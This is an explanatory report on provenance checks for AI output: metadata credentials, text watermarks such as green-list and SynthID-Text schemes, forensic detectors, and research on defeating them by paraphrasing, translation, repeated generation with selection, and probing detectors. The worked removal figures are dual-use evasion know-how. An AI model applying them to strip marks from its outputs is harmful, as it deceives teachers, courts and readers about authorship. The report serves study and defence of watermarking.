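# Filtering and altering AI outputs to defeat provenance and forensic checks

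## The traces AI outputs carry and how they are lost

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video that people often cannot tell apart from human work. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. Some methods record provenance when an AI system produces content, and others reconstruct it later from the content alone. All of them can fail, sometimes because a person deliberately defeats them and often because of ordinary actions such as taking a screenshot.

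Whether a machine made an output is a separate question from whose work went into it, which concerns the training data, the collection of existing works from which the model learned. Answering one question does little to answer the other. For example, an image can carry an intact signed label naming the generator that made it without depending on any identifiable artist's work, and a near copy of somebody's photograph can circulate with no label.

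### Metadata, watermarks and detectors

Metadata is information attached to a file alongside its content. Cameras have long added it to photographs, and anyone can edit it. Content Credentials add a cryptographic signature, following an open standard from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that follows the standard writes statements about where and when the file originated, how it was edited, and whether AI was used. It adds a hash, a short number computed from the content that changes if even one pixel does, and signs the whole bundle with a private key. A checking program recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

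A valid credential therefore establishes who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the signed statements are true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), points out that the owner of an ordinary personal computer has full control of every program on it, including the one that does the signing. The owner can therefore make that program sign false statements, and the signature will still be valid. Signing in a well-secured cloud service avoids much of this problem.

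The other weakness is that a credential is easy to remove because it is stored alongside the content. C2PA acknowledges this, and its remedy is to keep a copy of the credential online, where a checker can find it using a watermark in the content or a fingerprint (a hash designed to stay the same when the content changes slightly).

A watermark is a machine-readable pattern in the content itself. For an image, an encoder shifts pixel values by amounts too small to see, and a decoder later looks for the pattern. The pattern holds little information, often just a reference number. OpenAI puts both metadata and a watermark on its generated images because metadata can carry more detail and a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Finding a provider's watermark is good evidence that the provider's system handled the content at some point, but a failed check proves very little, since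 each provider's checker looks for that provider's own marks. Someone can also forge or transfer a mark so that a genuine photograph appears synthetic, which Young and colleagues describe as a "reversal" attack.

Forensic detectors need no mark because they are classifiers, programs that have learned from examples to tell human content from machine content by its ordinary features, such as the words and sentence patterns that models use often. Their great advantage is that they can be run even on the output of a freely downloadable model that never applied a watermark. Their results are much harder to interpret. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be around 95 percent accurate on images and video from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors fell below 70 percent on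 hard test sets. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note that text classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of writing and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. They expect the differences that classifiers depend on to shrink as models improve.

A detector's result is therefore based on how closely the content resembles AI output. No cryptographic key or signature backs the result, and a person wrongly accused because of it has no check comparable to recomputing a hash to show that it is wrong.

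### How a text watermark works

Text watermarks hide a pattern in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. A credential can be attached to text only if the document can store metadata, as PDF files can.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to draw one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins by calling the day cold, where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number decides between them, but with a watermark, a secret key combined with the last few words decides. The result looks just as random to a reader. Someone with the key can work out which candidates it favoured at each position and count how often the text matches. Watermarked text matches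 more often than unmarked text, which matches about as often as expected by chance.

The best-known early version is the green-list scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before each token, the program hashes the preceding token and uses the result to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the raw score of every green token before turning the scores into probabilities. Later versions, such as one of the three watermarks that *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) evaluates, hash several preceding tokens together with a secret key.

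A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.4. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and the two were equally likely before the bonus, "overcast" is now chosen over "grey" about 88 percent of the time. The bonus matters less when one word is almost certain. If "Obama" has a 99.9 percent chance of following "Barack" and is red, it still has a more than 99 percent chance after the bonus, even if every alternative is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this the soft rule. Their first version, the hard rule, banned red tokens and would have made "Barack Obama" impossible to write half the time.

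Detection needs the key and the hash function but not the language model. The detector rebuilds the two lists at every position and counts the green tokens. If T is the number of tokens, γ the green share of the vocabulary and G the green count, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is how many green tokens the text has above the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

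If each word counts as one token and half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked passage of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, give or take √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the detector finds 130, then z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2, so the surplus is more than four times the usual fluctuation. The same share of green words is much weaker evidence in a shorter passage. A 40-word passage that is also 65 percent green has 26 green words where 20 were expected, and its z is only 1.9.

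Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold a score must exceed for text to be flagged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use z > 4 in their main illustration, which gives a false positive rate (the share of unmarked text wrongly flagged) of about 3 in 100,000. For 200 tokens, that threshold corresponds to about 128 green tokens, so the passage above, with a score of 4.2, narrowly exceeds it. A passage with 120 green tokens would not be flagged, although unmarked text reaches that count only about once in 400 times. A lower threshold would catch it but would also produce more false positives.

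Watermarked text usually scores well above the detection threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a small open model to generate 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens each. The average passage contained about 160 green tokens, and the detector identified 98.4 percent of the passages.

The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that a test flags, not the probability that a flagged text is unmarked, which also depends on how much of the text tested is marked. A university that ran 100,000 human-written essays through this test would expect about three false flags. If the batch also included three marked essays, and the test caught all of them, about half its flags would be wrong. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the level at which Dathathri and colleagues compare watermarks, the same 100,000 essays would produce about 1,000 false flags.

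These figures are also valid only if each word is a separate coin toss, which is not the case when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name forty times gets forty green tokens from one toss. The usual remedy is to count each repeated phrase once.

Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024. It still uses a key and a few preceding words (four tokens in their experiments), but replaces the bonus with a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities (eight in their simplest illustration) and pairs them off. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, either 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random. Each later round uses new scores, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector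 averages these scores over the whole text.

A single round with two candidates shows where the signal comes from. When the two draws are different words, at least one of them scores 1 three times in four, so the winner averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. When both draws are the same word, the average stays at 0.5. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance, the draws differ half the time and the winner averages 0.625. After "2 + 2 =" the draws practically never differ, so the output carries almost no signal.

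The two methods affect the model's writing differently. The green-list bonus changes the word probabilities, so a stronger mark can reduce quality. In a two-candidate tournament, the favoured words change with every seed, and averaged over seeds, each word appears exactly as often as it would without the mark. Dathathri and colleagues call this non-distortion. They tested the method on roughly 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, half of them marked, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates of marked and unmarked responses differed by 0.02 percentage points or less. However, they found that marking makes repeated answers to the same prompt less varied.

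Claude's watermark, which Anthropic began rolling out in 2026 to meet an EU duty to mark AI-generated content, is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic says it belongs to a family of methods, dating back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that change only the source of the randomness. The green-list scheme does not fit that description, and results for one method do not necessarily apply to the other.

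Both methods have little room for a mark in short passages, exact facts and most computer code, which offer few free choices. When a person asks Claude only to correct grammar, only the corrections can carry the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the passages in which their watermark was undetectable typically came from memorisation, where the model reproduced human-written text almost word for word, so the watermark is weakest in the outputs that owe most to a particular source.

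### Whose work went into it

Training data attribution means identifying the part of the training data responsible for an output. The standard definition is counterfactual. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) describes it as removing a training example, retraining the model without it, and measuring how much the behaviour of interest changes. Retraining for every example in a large collection would take too much computation, so researchers often rely on approximations such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving an item out from the mathematics of the trained model. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that scoring items one at a time ignores interactions between them, such as two near-duplicates that each make the other dispensable. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*,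 let the removed unit be one image, all pictures of one person or all works by one artist, and they measure the largest change that any single removal can cause, the counterfactual radius. Resemblance does not establish attribution in this sense, because a generated picture may look very like a painting in the training set and yet come out nearly the same when the model is trained without that painter's work.

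Providers add watermarks and credentials, but no mark in the file records how an output depends on the model's training data. That dependence comes from how the model was trained, and an outsider without the model and its data can rarely test it.

### Accident, alteration and selection

Much provenance information is lost by accident. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists screenshots, re-saving and format conversion among the ways a file loses its credential. Copying text out of a document leaves the document's metadata behind, but a watermark in the wording is copied with the text.

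Ordinary editing weakens a text watermark gradually. If someone who doesn't know the lists changes 200 words of a 1,000-word text in which every word was green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that about 200 words turn red, partly because each changed word also reshuffles the list for the next word. The remaining 800 green words still give a z-score of about 19. Each edit damages more of the watermark when the lists depend on a longer window of preceding words, a trade-off that *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes. Heavy rewriting, translation by another tool, or mixing the passage into other writing can erase the signal. Claude's watermark can also appear by accident where people may not expect it, such as in a human author's essay that Claude has translated.

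A missing credential looks the same whether a messaging app dropped it or a forger stripped it, so its absence alone is not evidence of evasion.

People who set out to defeat a check can alter an output by removing its metadata, changing its pixels or rewriting its sentences. In this report, paraphrase laundering means rewriting generated text so that a watermark or forensic detector no longer recognises its source. They can also generate repeatedly and keep only the outputs that pass. This selection leaves no edit for an investigator to find, because the released item is exactly what the model produced. But it requires a way to score candidates, which is one reason to restrict access to watermark detectors. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to businesses that have their own marking obligations.

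Selection works on the second question too. Dai and Gifford observe that, to guarantee unattributable images, one could "simply keep generating samples" until a sample has a low enough counterfactual radius. This is attribution-threshold filtering, and whoever trained the model is best placed to do it.

There are therefore three kinds of actor: users, toolmakers and providers. Users may strip the traces from individual outputs or rewrite them, for reasons ranging from fraud to embarrassment about having used AI. Toolmakers build and distribute software that does this for them. *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that watermark removers spread quickly on the code-sharing site GitHub after Anthropic's announcement. Providers develop AI systems or put them on the market. They decide whether outputs carry a mark, who may check for it,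 what data goes into training and which outputs a filter lets through. Providers can therefore determine whether every output is traceable before anyone sees it, while a user who wants an untraceable text has to alter each finished copy.

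## What theory says about beating a detector by rewriting or selecting

A person who paraphrases a machine-written text, or generates many and keeps one, needs a version that the detector doesn't flag and that is still good enough to use. Two theoretical papers from 2023 suggest that such a version usually exists, or will exist as models improve. Both results depend on assumptions that other researchers have since examined.

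### Machine text that resembles human text

A forensic detector can exploit only the differences between human and machine writing, so its best possible performance depends on how large those differences are. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) quantify this relationship using the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources of text assign to the same set of texts. TV is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

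The texts that a detector flags form such a set. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible catch rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If the total variation distance (TV) between machine and human text is 0.2, no detector can score above 0.68. A university could catch 90 percent of machine-written essays while flagging 1 percent of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

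The theorem holds for any two sources. The prediction that detection will get harder also assumes that better models write more like humans, and the evidence for this is thin. Sadasivan and colleagues trained small networks on artificial sequences three tokens long, and compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after reducing its vocabulary to five classes of token. Larger models came closer to the original data in both experiments. Assistants in 2026 still have recognisable habits, such as the overuse of "quietly", which Anthropic mentions. The assumption is more plausible when someone deliberately trains a model to imitate a particular group of writers.

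The bound also depends on how much text the detector sees. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that if the two sources differ at all, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 40 percent of human posts and 60 percent of machine posts. One post is weak evidence, but a detector could check 100 independent posts from each account and flag the account if the phrase appears in more than 50 of them. It would catch about 97 percent of the machine accounts and wrongly flag about 2 percent of the human ones. If the gap were 2 percentage points instead of 20, similar reliability would take about 10,000 posts.

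The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) concludes that the original bound is too pessimistic because it leaves out text length and the number of samples. That criticism is fair for a platform that can examine an account's whole history, but it is much less relevant to a teacher with one short essay.

A watermark deliberately makes AI text differ from human text. For a given key, marked text contains far more of the favoured words than human text does, so TV can be close to 1 even when the prose sounds human. Sadasivan and colleagues note that paraphrasing can reduce this distance, because the detector is then measuring the paraphrasing tool's word choices.

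### Small changes that preserve quality

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, ask whether any watermark can withstand this. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak watermark resists only specified changes, such as edits to a limited number of words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker has two things:

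- a way to judge whether a candidate answers the prompt at least as well as the original did, which they call a quality oracle
- a way to make small random changes that have some fixed chance of preserving quality and that, when repeated, lead reasonably quickly across the whole range of good answers, which they call a perturbation oracle.

In the proof, the attacker repeatedly changes the text, keeping each change that preserves quality and rejecting the others. After enough changes, the current text no longer depends on the starting text, and so no longer depends on the watermark key. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag very few texts unrelated to its key, so it will almost certainly not flag this one. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, or even which watermark the provider uses.

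The final text has to be as good as the original but need not have the same meaning. If the prompt asked for an essay, any essay that would earn the same grade will do. That may suit a student, but it is less useful to someone who wants to convey a particular argument or set of facts.

Some prompts have only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. Any change to that answer would make it worse, so there is no room for a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues extend this in a thought experiment. If a model could follow a prompt with so many conditions that only one good answer met them all, it couldn't watermark that answer. The models of 2023 couldn't follow such prompts reliably, but the example illustrates why Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to favour the attacker.

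In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions. To see whether repeated editing erases a text's origin, they took two answers to the same prompt, edited one repeatedly, and had language models identify which answer the result came from. If the edits had erased all trace of the original, the models would have done no better than chance. In 4,555 tests, with up to 1,000 word changes or 100 rewrites of the whole document, one model identified the origin almost 99 percent of the time, and stronger models identified it in all the remaining cases. Against human judgements of 795 edited texts, the best automated judge of quality scored 77 percent on F1, a measure that balances wrong approvals against missed ones. The attacks removed the mark about a quarter of the time, but only about a tenth of the time when counting only texts that passed a human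 quality check.

The second assumption failed within the limits they tested, and the first held only roughly, with judges built on models from 2024. But an attacker doesn't need the final text to be independent of the starting text. A thoroughly reworded article can lose its original pattern of word choices and still be recognisable by its topic, facts and structure. The experiment undermines the assumptions behind Zhang and colleagues' proof, but it doesn't show whether ordinary paraphrasing removes a watermark.

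Harel-Canada and colleagues also note that removal matters only when the attacker's own tools are weaker than the marked model, because anyone with an equally good unmarked model could use that instead.

### Watermarks with proofs of their own

Cryptographers have proved results in favour of watermarks too. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program can tell marked content from unmarked content without the key. Such a mark does no noticeable harm to quality, but it may still be easy to remove.

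Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, explain the gap using images. They start with a pseudorandom error-correcting code, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. The code produces a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can still recognise it after a limited number of bits have flipped. An image generator starts from random noise, which is a list of 16,384 numbers in some versions of Stable Diffusion, and the watermark uses the code to make each number positive or negative. The detector estimates the starting noise from the finished image and reads the signs.

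An attacker who knows that the signs carry the code can aim small changes at them, even though the marked image looks exactly like an unmarked one. An earlier defence hid the signs with a secret mathematical rotation. Lee and Chang show that an attacker who gets enough answers from the detector can work out that rotation and reuse it on every later image. Their scheme adds a fresh rotation for each image. They prove that an attacker who submits a batch of queries beforehand gains essentially no advantage over one who adds random noise about 1.4 (√2) times as strong.

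This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result, because their attacker may switch to any equally good answer, while Lee and Chang limit how far the attacker may change the image's underlying numbers. Lee and Chang's watermark is therefore weak in Zhang and colleagues' terms, and strong enough noise still removes it. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who choose each query based on the last answer. Lee and Chang think such an attacker could probably break the scheme with enough queries.

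A more robust watermark also lets a forger put more false or offensive words under the provider's name. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) define a text watermark as robust if the detector still recognises it, with high probability, after any set of edits up to a given size. This definition covers harmful edits as well as harmless ones. In their example, changing a few words of a marked biography turns Alan Turing into an American born in 1950, and the passage keeps its z-score of 5.98.

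### How much rewriting a mark survives

The green-list example from the previous section shows how rewriting dilutes a mark. A 200-word passage had 130 green words where chance predicts 100, which gave z ≈ 4.2. Suppose someone who doesn't know the lists replaces 60 percent of the words. The 80 surviving words are still 65 percent green, so they include 52 green words. Half of the 120 new words are green by chance, which adds 60. The expected total is 112, and

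z = (112 − 100) / √50 ≈ 1.7,

well below the threshold of 4. In a 1,200-word text with the same initial share of green words, the same rewriting leaves 312 + 360 = 672 green words where chance predicts 600, and z = 72 / √300 ≈ 4.2. The surplus of green words grows in proportion to the length, while the typical chance fluctuation grows only with its square root. However, 4.2 is an average, and only slightly more than half of such rewritten texts would exceed 4.

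This calculation assumes that replacing a word does not change its neighbours' colours. In the real scheme, the preceding word determines the lists, so a surviving word is sure to keep its colour only if the word before it also survives. If the replacements are scattered at random, this happens at only 16 percent of positions (0.4 × 0.4). The z-score of the 1,200-word text then averages about 1.7, and raising the average to 4 would take roughly 7,000 words. If the rewriter leaves whole sentences untouched, the simpler calculation is nearly right. If the lists depend on the four preceding words, five words in a row must survive, which happens at about 1 percent of positions when replacements are random.

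Knowing the lists makes each change more effective. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' example of an all-green 1,000-token text, 200 blind changes would leave a z-score of about 19. A person who knew the lists could choose each of the 200 replacements so that it and the next token both turned red, which would reduce the score to 6.3. They estimate that even this person would have to change about a quarter of a long text to remove the watermark.

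Anthropic accepts that replacing every word removes Claude's watermark, and says it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. This doubt is reasonable when a person does the rewriting, but text paraphrased by another model is still machine-written.

### Keeping only the outputs that pass

Selection works without any edits because watermarked texts vary in how strongly they carry the mark. Suppose their z-scores are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector flags scores of 4 or higher. About one text in 44 would then pass. Someone would need to generate 44 texts on average to get one that passes, and about 130 for a 95 percent chance of getting one.

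Length matters even more here than it does for rewriting. Doubling the length multiplies the average score by √2, to about 8.5, while the standard deviation stays near 1, so fewer than one in 250,000 texts score below 4. Selecting each half separately doesn't avoid the problem if the detector scores the whole text, because two halves that each score 3.9 have a combined score of about 5.5.

Rewriting and selection work better together. Under the simpler calculation, the 1,200-word text above averaged 4.2 after rewriting, so about 44 percent of such rewrites would fall below 4, and two or three attempts would usually be enough to get one that does.

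Assuming a standard deviation of 1 probably overstates how well the detector works. Using the average number of green tokens in their experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that about 5 marked texts in 10 million would escape detection. The actual rate was 1.6 percent, mostly because the model had few free choices in some passages. That rate comes from many different prompts, so it doesn't mean that one draw in 60 will pass on every prompt. Getting a pass by asking repeatedly may be much harder for an open-ended essay than for a list of facts.

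A selected text also keeps most of its signal. In the first example, the texts that fall below 4 still score about 3.6 on average, and only about one unmarked text in 7,000 scores that high. They pass at the chosen threshold, but an investigator with other grounds for suspicion could still treat the score as evidence.

### Who may use the detector

Selection depends on access to the detector's score, or at least its verdict, because the one text in 44 that would pass looks like the other 43. Anyone can get this information from a public forensic detector, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that five queries were enough to fool most of the detectors they tried. But Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI labs keep their watermark detectors and keys under tight control.

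Keeping a detector secret limits evasion, but it also prevents teachers, editors and readers from checking a text, which is the main purpose of a watermark. EU rules are pushing providers to open their detectors. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a free public tester would let anyone "keep tweaking until it comes back negative". Honest checkers and evaders submit the same kind of query, so the tester serves both.

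An evader's success depends on how much the detector reveals. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers who had no access to a detector, those who got a yes-or-no answer, and those who got a score for every token. For one watermark based on Aaronson's 2022 proposal, rephrasing removed the mark from 70 percent of texts without a detector, 81 percent with yes-or-no answers, and nearly all with token scores. The difference was greater for forging the mark on human-written text, where changing a tenth of the words succeeded less than 1 percent of the time with yes-or-no answers and 56 percent of the time with token scores. A single precise score for the whole text is almost as revealing as token scores, because an attacker can change one word and see how the score changes.

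Coarse answers from a detector make forgery and targeted editing much harder, but they do little against selection, which needs only a pass or a fail. They still leave the evader unsure how far below the threshold a text has fallen. Milis and colleagues found that when attackers stopped editing as soon as a public detector passed a text, the text often failed a more sensitive private test.

Pang and colleagues suggest adding noise to the reported score. They calculate the noise from the submitted text, so repeating the query gives the same result and the attacker can't average the noise away. This works well against forgery but less well against removal, for which they also recommend rate limits, identity checks and monitoring for unusual patterns of use.

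Rate limits work best when each query depends on the previous answer. They are weaker against selection, because a person can generate all the candidates first and spread the checks across several accounts. At ten checks a day, one account would need four or five days to make 44 checks, and five accounts would need one. Lee and Chang make the same point about much larger attacks. Recovering the secret rotation in the earlier image defence takes roughly 270 million queries for a 16,384-number image, but an attacker can run them in parallel and needs to do so only once. For selection, the length of the text often protects better than the rate limit, since 250,000 checks for a single document are much harder to hide than 44.

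Ideally, anyone could verify a mark but nobody could use the detector to remove or forge it. Some researchers have tried to achieve this by embedding cryptographic signatures in text, but according to Milis and colleagues, no such method is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. Their compromise picks one of two keys at random for each token. The provider publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private. An attacker guided by the public detector mainly changes the public half of the signal, and the resulting imbalance between the halves is evidence of tampering.

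The compromise works better against some attacks than others. Ordinary rephrasing weakens both halves equally, leaving no imbalance. Attackers who knew about the tampering test and could see token scores got up to 45 percent of their forgeries past both private checks. When they rephrased text to remove the mark, they succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for attackers with no detector. When the detector gave only yes-or-no answers, attackers removed the mark about as often as they did without a detector.

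Splitting the key also weakens selection, but it makes the public detector less sensitive. If the combined score averages 6 and the two halves vary independently, each half averages about 4.2. About two in five marked texts would then score below 4 on the public half, so an evader would quickly find one that passes the public check. Its combined score would still average about 5.3, and the provider would usually catch it. But the public detector would also miss about two in five marked texts of that length that nobody had tried to disguise.

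## Experiments on removing watermarks and disguising generated content

Experiments on removal measure how often a detector still recognises altered content, and how much of the original meaning and quality remains. Results for the same watermark range from almost complete survival to almost complete loss. Much of this variation comes from differences in text length, the rewriting tool and the detection threshold.

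### Paraphrased and translated text

Later work builds on a study by Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained a paraphrasing model on 6.3 million pairs of passages with similar meaning but different wording, taken from different English translations of the same foreign novels. They then used the model to rewrite 300-token passages from several language models, and set every detector to a false positive rate of 1 percent.

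The strongest rewriting reduced detection of the green-list watermark in GPT-2's passages from 100 percent to 57.2 percent. It also reduced the detection rate of DetectGPT, which checks whether a text is more probable under a model than slightly altered versions of it, from 70.3 percent to 4.6 percent. The lightest rewriting left the watermark detectable in 97.1 percent of passages but cut DetectGPT's rate to 28.7 percent. By an automatic measure, about 94 percent of the strongest rewrites were closer in meaning to the original than the average human paraphrase is. Krishna and colleagues rewrote each passage only once, so these figures don't include the further gain from producing several versions and keeping one that evades detection.

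SynthID-Text came out the following year. In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it and nine other watermarks against 12 kinds of alteration. The table gives the share of texts each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent. A mid-sized open model wrote the texts, which were conclusions to academic papers, and Krishna and colleagues' model paraphrased them.

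| Watermark | Unaltered | Light paraphrase | Heavier paraphrase | Translation into French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| Green list | 99.3% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Aaronson's scheme | 99.6% | 64.0% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |

Unigram is a green-list watermark that uses the same green words throughout, so changing some words doesn't affect whether the remaining ones count as green. In the other three, each edit also weakens the mark in the words that follow. But anyone who collects enough text marked with Unigram can begin to work out which words it favours.

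Some alterations hinder watermark detection much less than others. SynthID-Text remained detectable in 91.9 percent of texts after synonym replacement, but in only 3.9 percent when a marked passage made up a tenth of a longer document. Combining alterations doesn't always help the evader. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) tested the green-list scheme, Unigram and Aaronson's scheme, and found that translating and then paraphrasing a text weakened the watermark no more than translation alone.

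General-purpose chatbots remove watermarks more effectively than the specialist paraphraser. Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite 100 detected texts for each watermark. After one rewrite, fewer than 30 percent were still detectable, even for Unigram.

Newer models are at least as effective at removing watermarks by rewriting. *VOW* (2026) introduces a watermark whose detection results outsiders can verify, and compares it with five others on 500 texts rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. With detectors set to a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent, every version of the VOW mark was detected less than 10 percent of the time after rewriting with either model. None of the other marks remained reliably detectable. Replacing 30 percent of the main words with synonyms weakened detection far less, and most of the marks were still detected more than 85 percent of the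 time in longer texts. The comparison doesn't include SynthID-Text, but SynthID-Text was similar to the green-list scheme in Liang and colleagues' tests, so a very different result is unlikely.

Hwang, Park and Ok (2025) report the highest removal rates in *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion*. Their rewriting method specifically targets watermarks, but it needs no key, detector access or knowledge of the scheme. In a test with 500 prompts and passages of 230 tokens, it evaded detection more than 99 percent of the time for seven watermarks, including Aaronson's. The rewrites also stayed closer in meaning to the originals than those from earlier methods.

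One recent test of SynthID-Text is much weaker evidence than its 98 percent removal rate suggests. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) asked whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court. The detector recognised only 6 of the 30 watermarked passages before anyone altered them. After a small open model paraphrased the passages, 58 of the 59 rewrites of those six no longer triggered the detector. Slight damage is enough to push a score from just above the threshold to below it, so the removal rate probably reflects the weak original signal more than the effect of paraphrasing. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4 percent), and these false positives are more worrying for a court.

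### When a removal counts as successful

Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) report much lower removal rates in *Vaporizer*. They applied nine kinds of alteration to texts from 100 prompts, and the most effective, a paraphrasing model called Pegasus, removed the SynthID-Text watermark only 14 percent of the time. But they count a removal as successful only if the detection score falls below 0.5, which is about the average for unmarked text, so a detector with that threshold would also flag about half of human-written text.

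Their figures make it possible to estimate the result for a more realistic threshold. Unmarked texts had an average score of 0.501 and a standard deviation of 0.009. If the scores follow a bell curve, a false positive rate of 1 percent requires a threshold of about

0.501 + 2.33 × 0.009 ≈ 0.522.

Replacing words with synonyms reduced the average score of marked texts to 0.512, again with a standard deviation of 0.009. About 86 percent of those texts would therefore escape detection, compared with the 9 percent that Ng and colleagues report. Pegasus, which ranks first under their definition, would succeed only about a third of the time, because its scores varied widely around a higher average of 0.538.

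The choice of threshold matters even more for Unigram, which Ng and colleagues consider the most resistant of the three watermarks they tested. They count a watermark as removed only if the z-score falls below 0, and by that definition paraphrasing with Pegasus removed Unigram 23 percent of the time. But the highest z-score after paraphrasing was 3.54, so a detector with the common threshold of 4 would have missed every text.

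Changing individual words adds noticeable grammatical errors. Watermarked texts averaged 2 errors before alteration, about 10 after word swapping and 24 after synonym replacement. Texts altered with Pegasus had almost none, but they strayed further from the original meaning by an automatic measure. A student who handed in an essay with 24 errors might avoid the watermark detector but still attract the teacher's attention.

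Fluent rewrites can also lose content. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) studies watermarks that a model adds by following instructions in its prompt. It compares plain paraphrasing with RLCracker, a watermark remover trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. For one type of watermark, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, RLCracker evaded detection in 98.6 percent of texts and plain paraphrasing in 39.2 percent.

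A language model then graded how much of each answer's content remained, on a scale from 1 to 5. When only evasions that scored at least 4.5 were counted, RLCracker's success rate was 7.3 percent and plain paraphrasing's was 38.7 percent. RLCracker's advantage on this watermark therefore came from rewrites that left out part of the answer. Such omissions matter far more to someone who needs every fact in a report than to someone producing filler for a website.

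### Detectors designed for rewritten text

Better detectors can recover some of the signal that paraphrasing weakens. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compares the usual z-score for a whole text with a detector that uses features chosen to withstand rewriting. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the new detector caught 84 percent of 1,500-token texts that had been paraphrased once, while the z-score caught 42 percent. After eight rounds of paraphrasing by two alternating models, the figures were 64 and 24 percent, but by then the quality of the texts had fallen severely. A short essay would provide much less evidence for either detector.

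Other researchers have changed the watermark. *DualGuard* (2025) reports that its mark kept an AUROC above 0.95 after GPT-4.1 rewrote the text or translated it into Chinese and back. But AUROC also counts performance at thresholds that would produce far too many false accusations. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts form two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent. DualGuard's result is still much better than most, but it doesn't show that the mark is reliable enough for settings where a wrong accusation does serious harm.

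Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which the provider stores everything its model writes. When someone submits a text for checking, the provider searches the store for a passage with similar content, so the text needs no watermark. A paraphraser that preserves meaning must also preserve much of what the search matches. With a store of 3,000 answers to questions, the method detected 97.8 percent of the strongest paraphrases of GPT-2's answers, compared with 55.8 percent for the green-list watermark.

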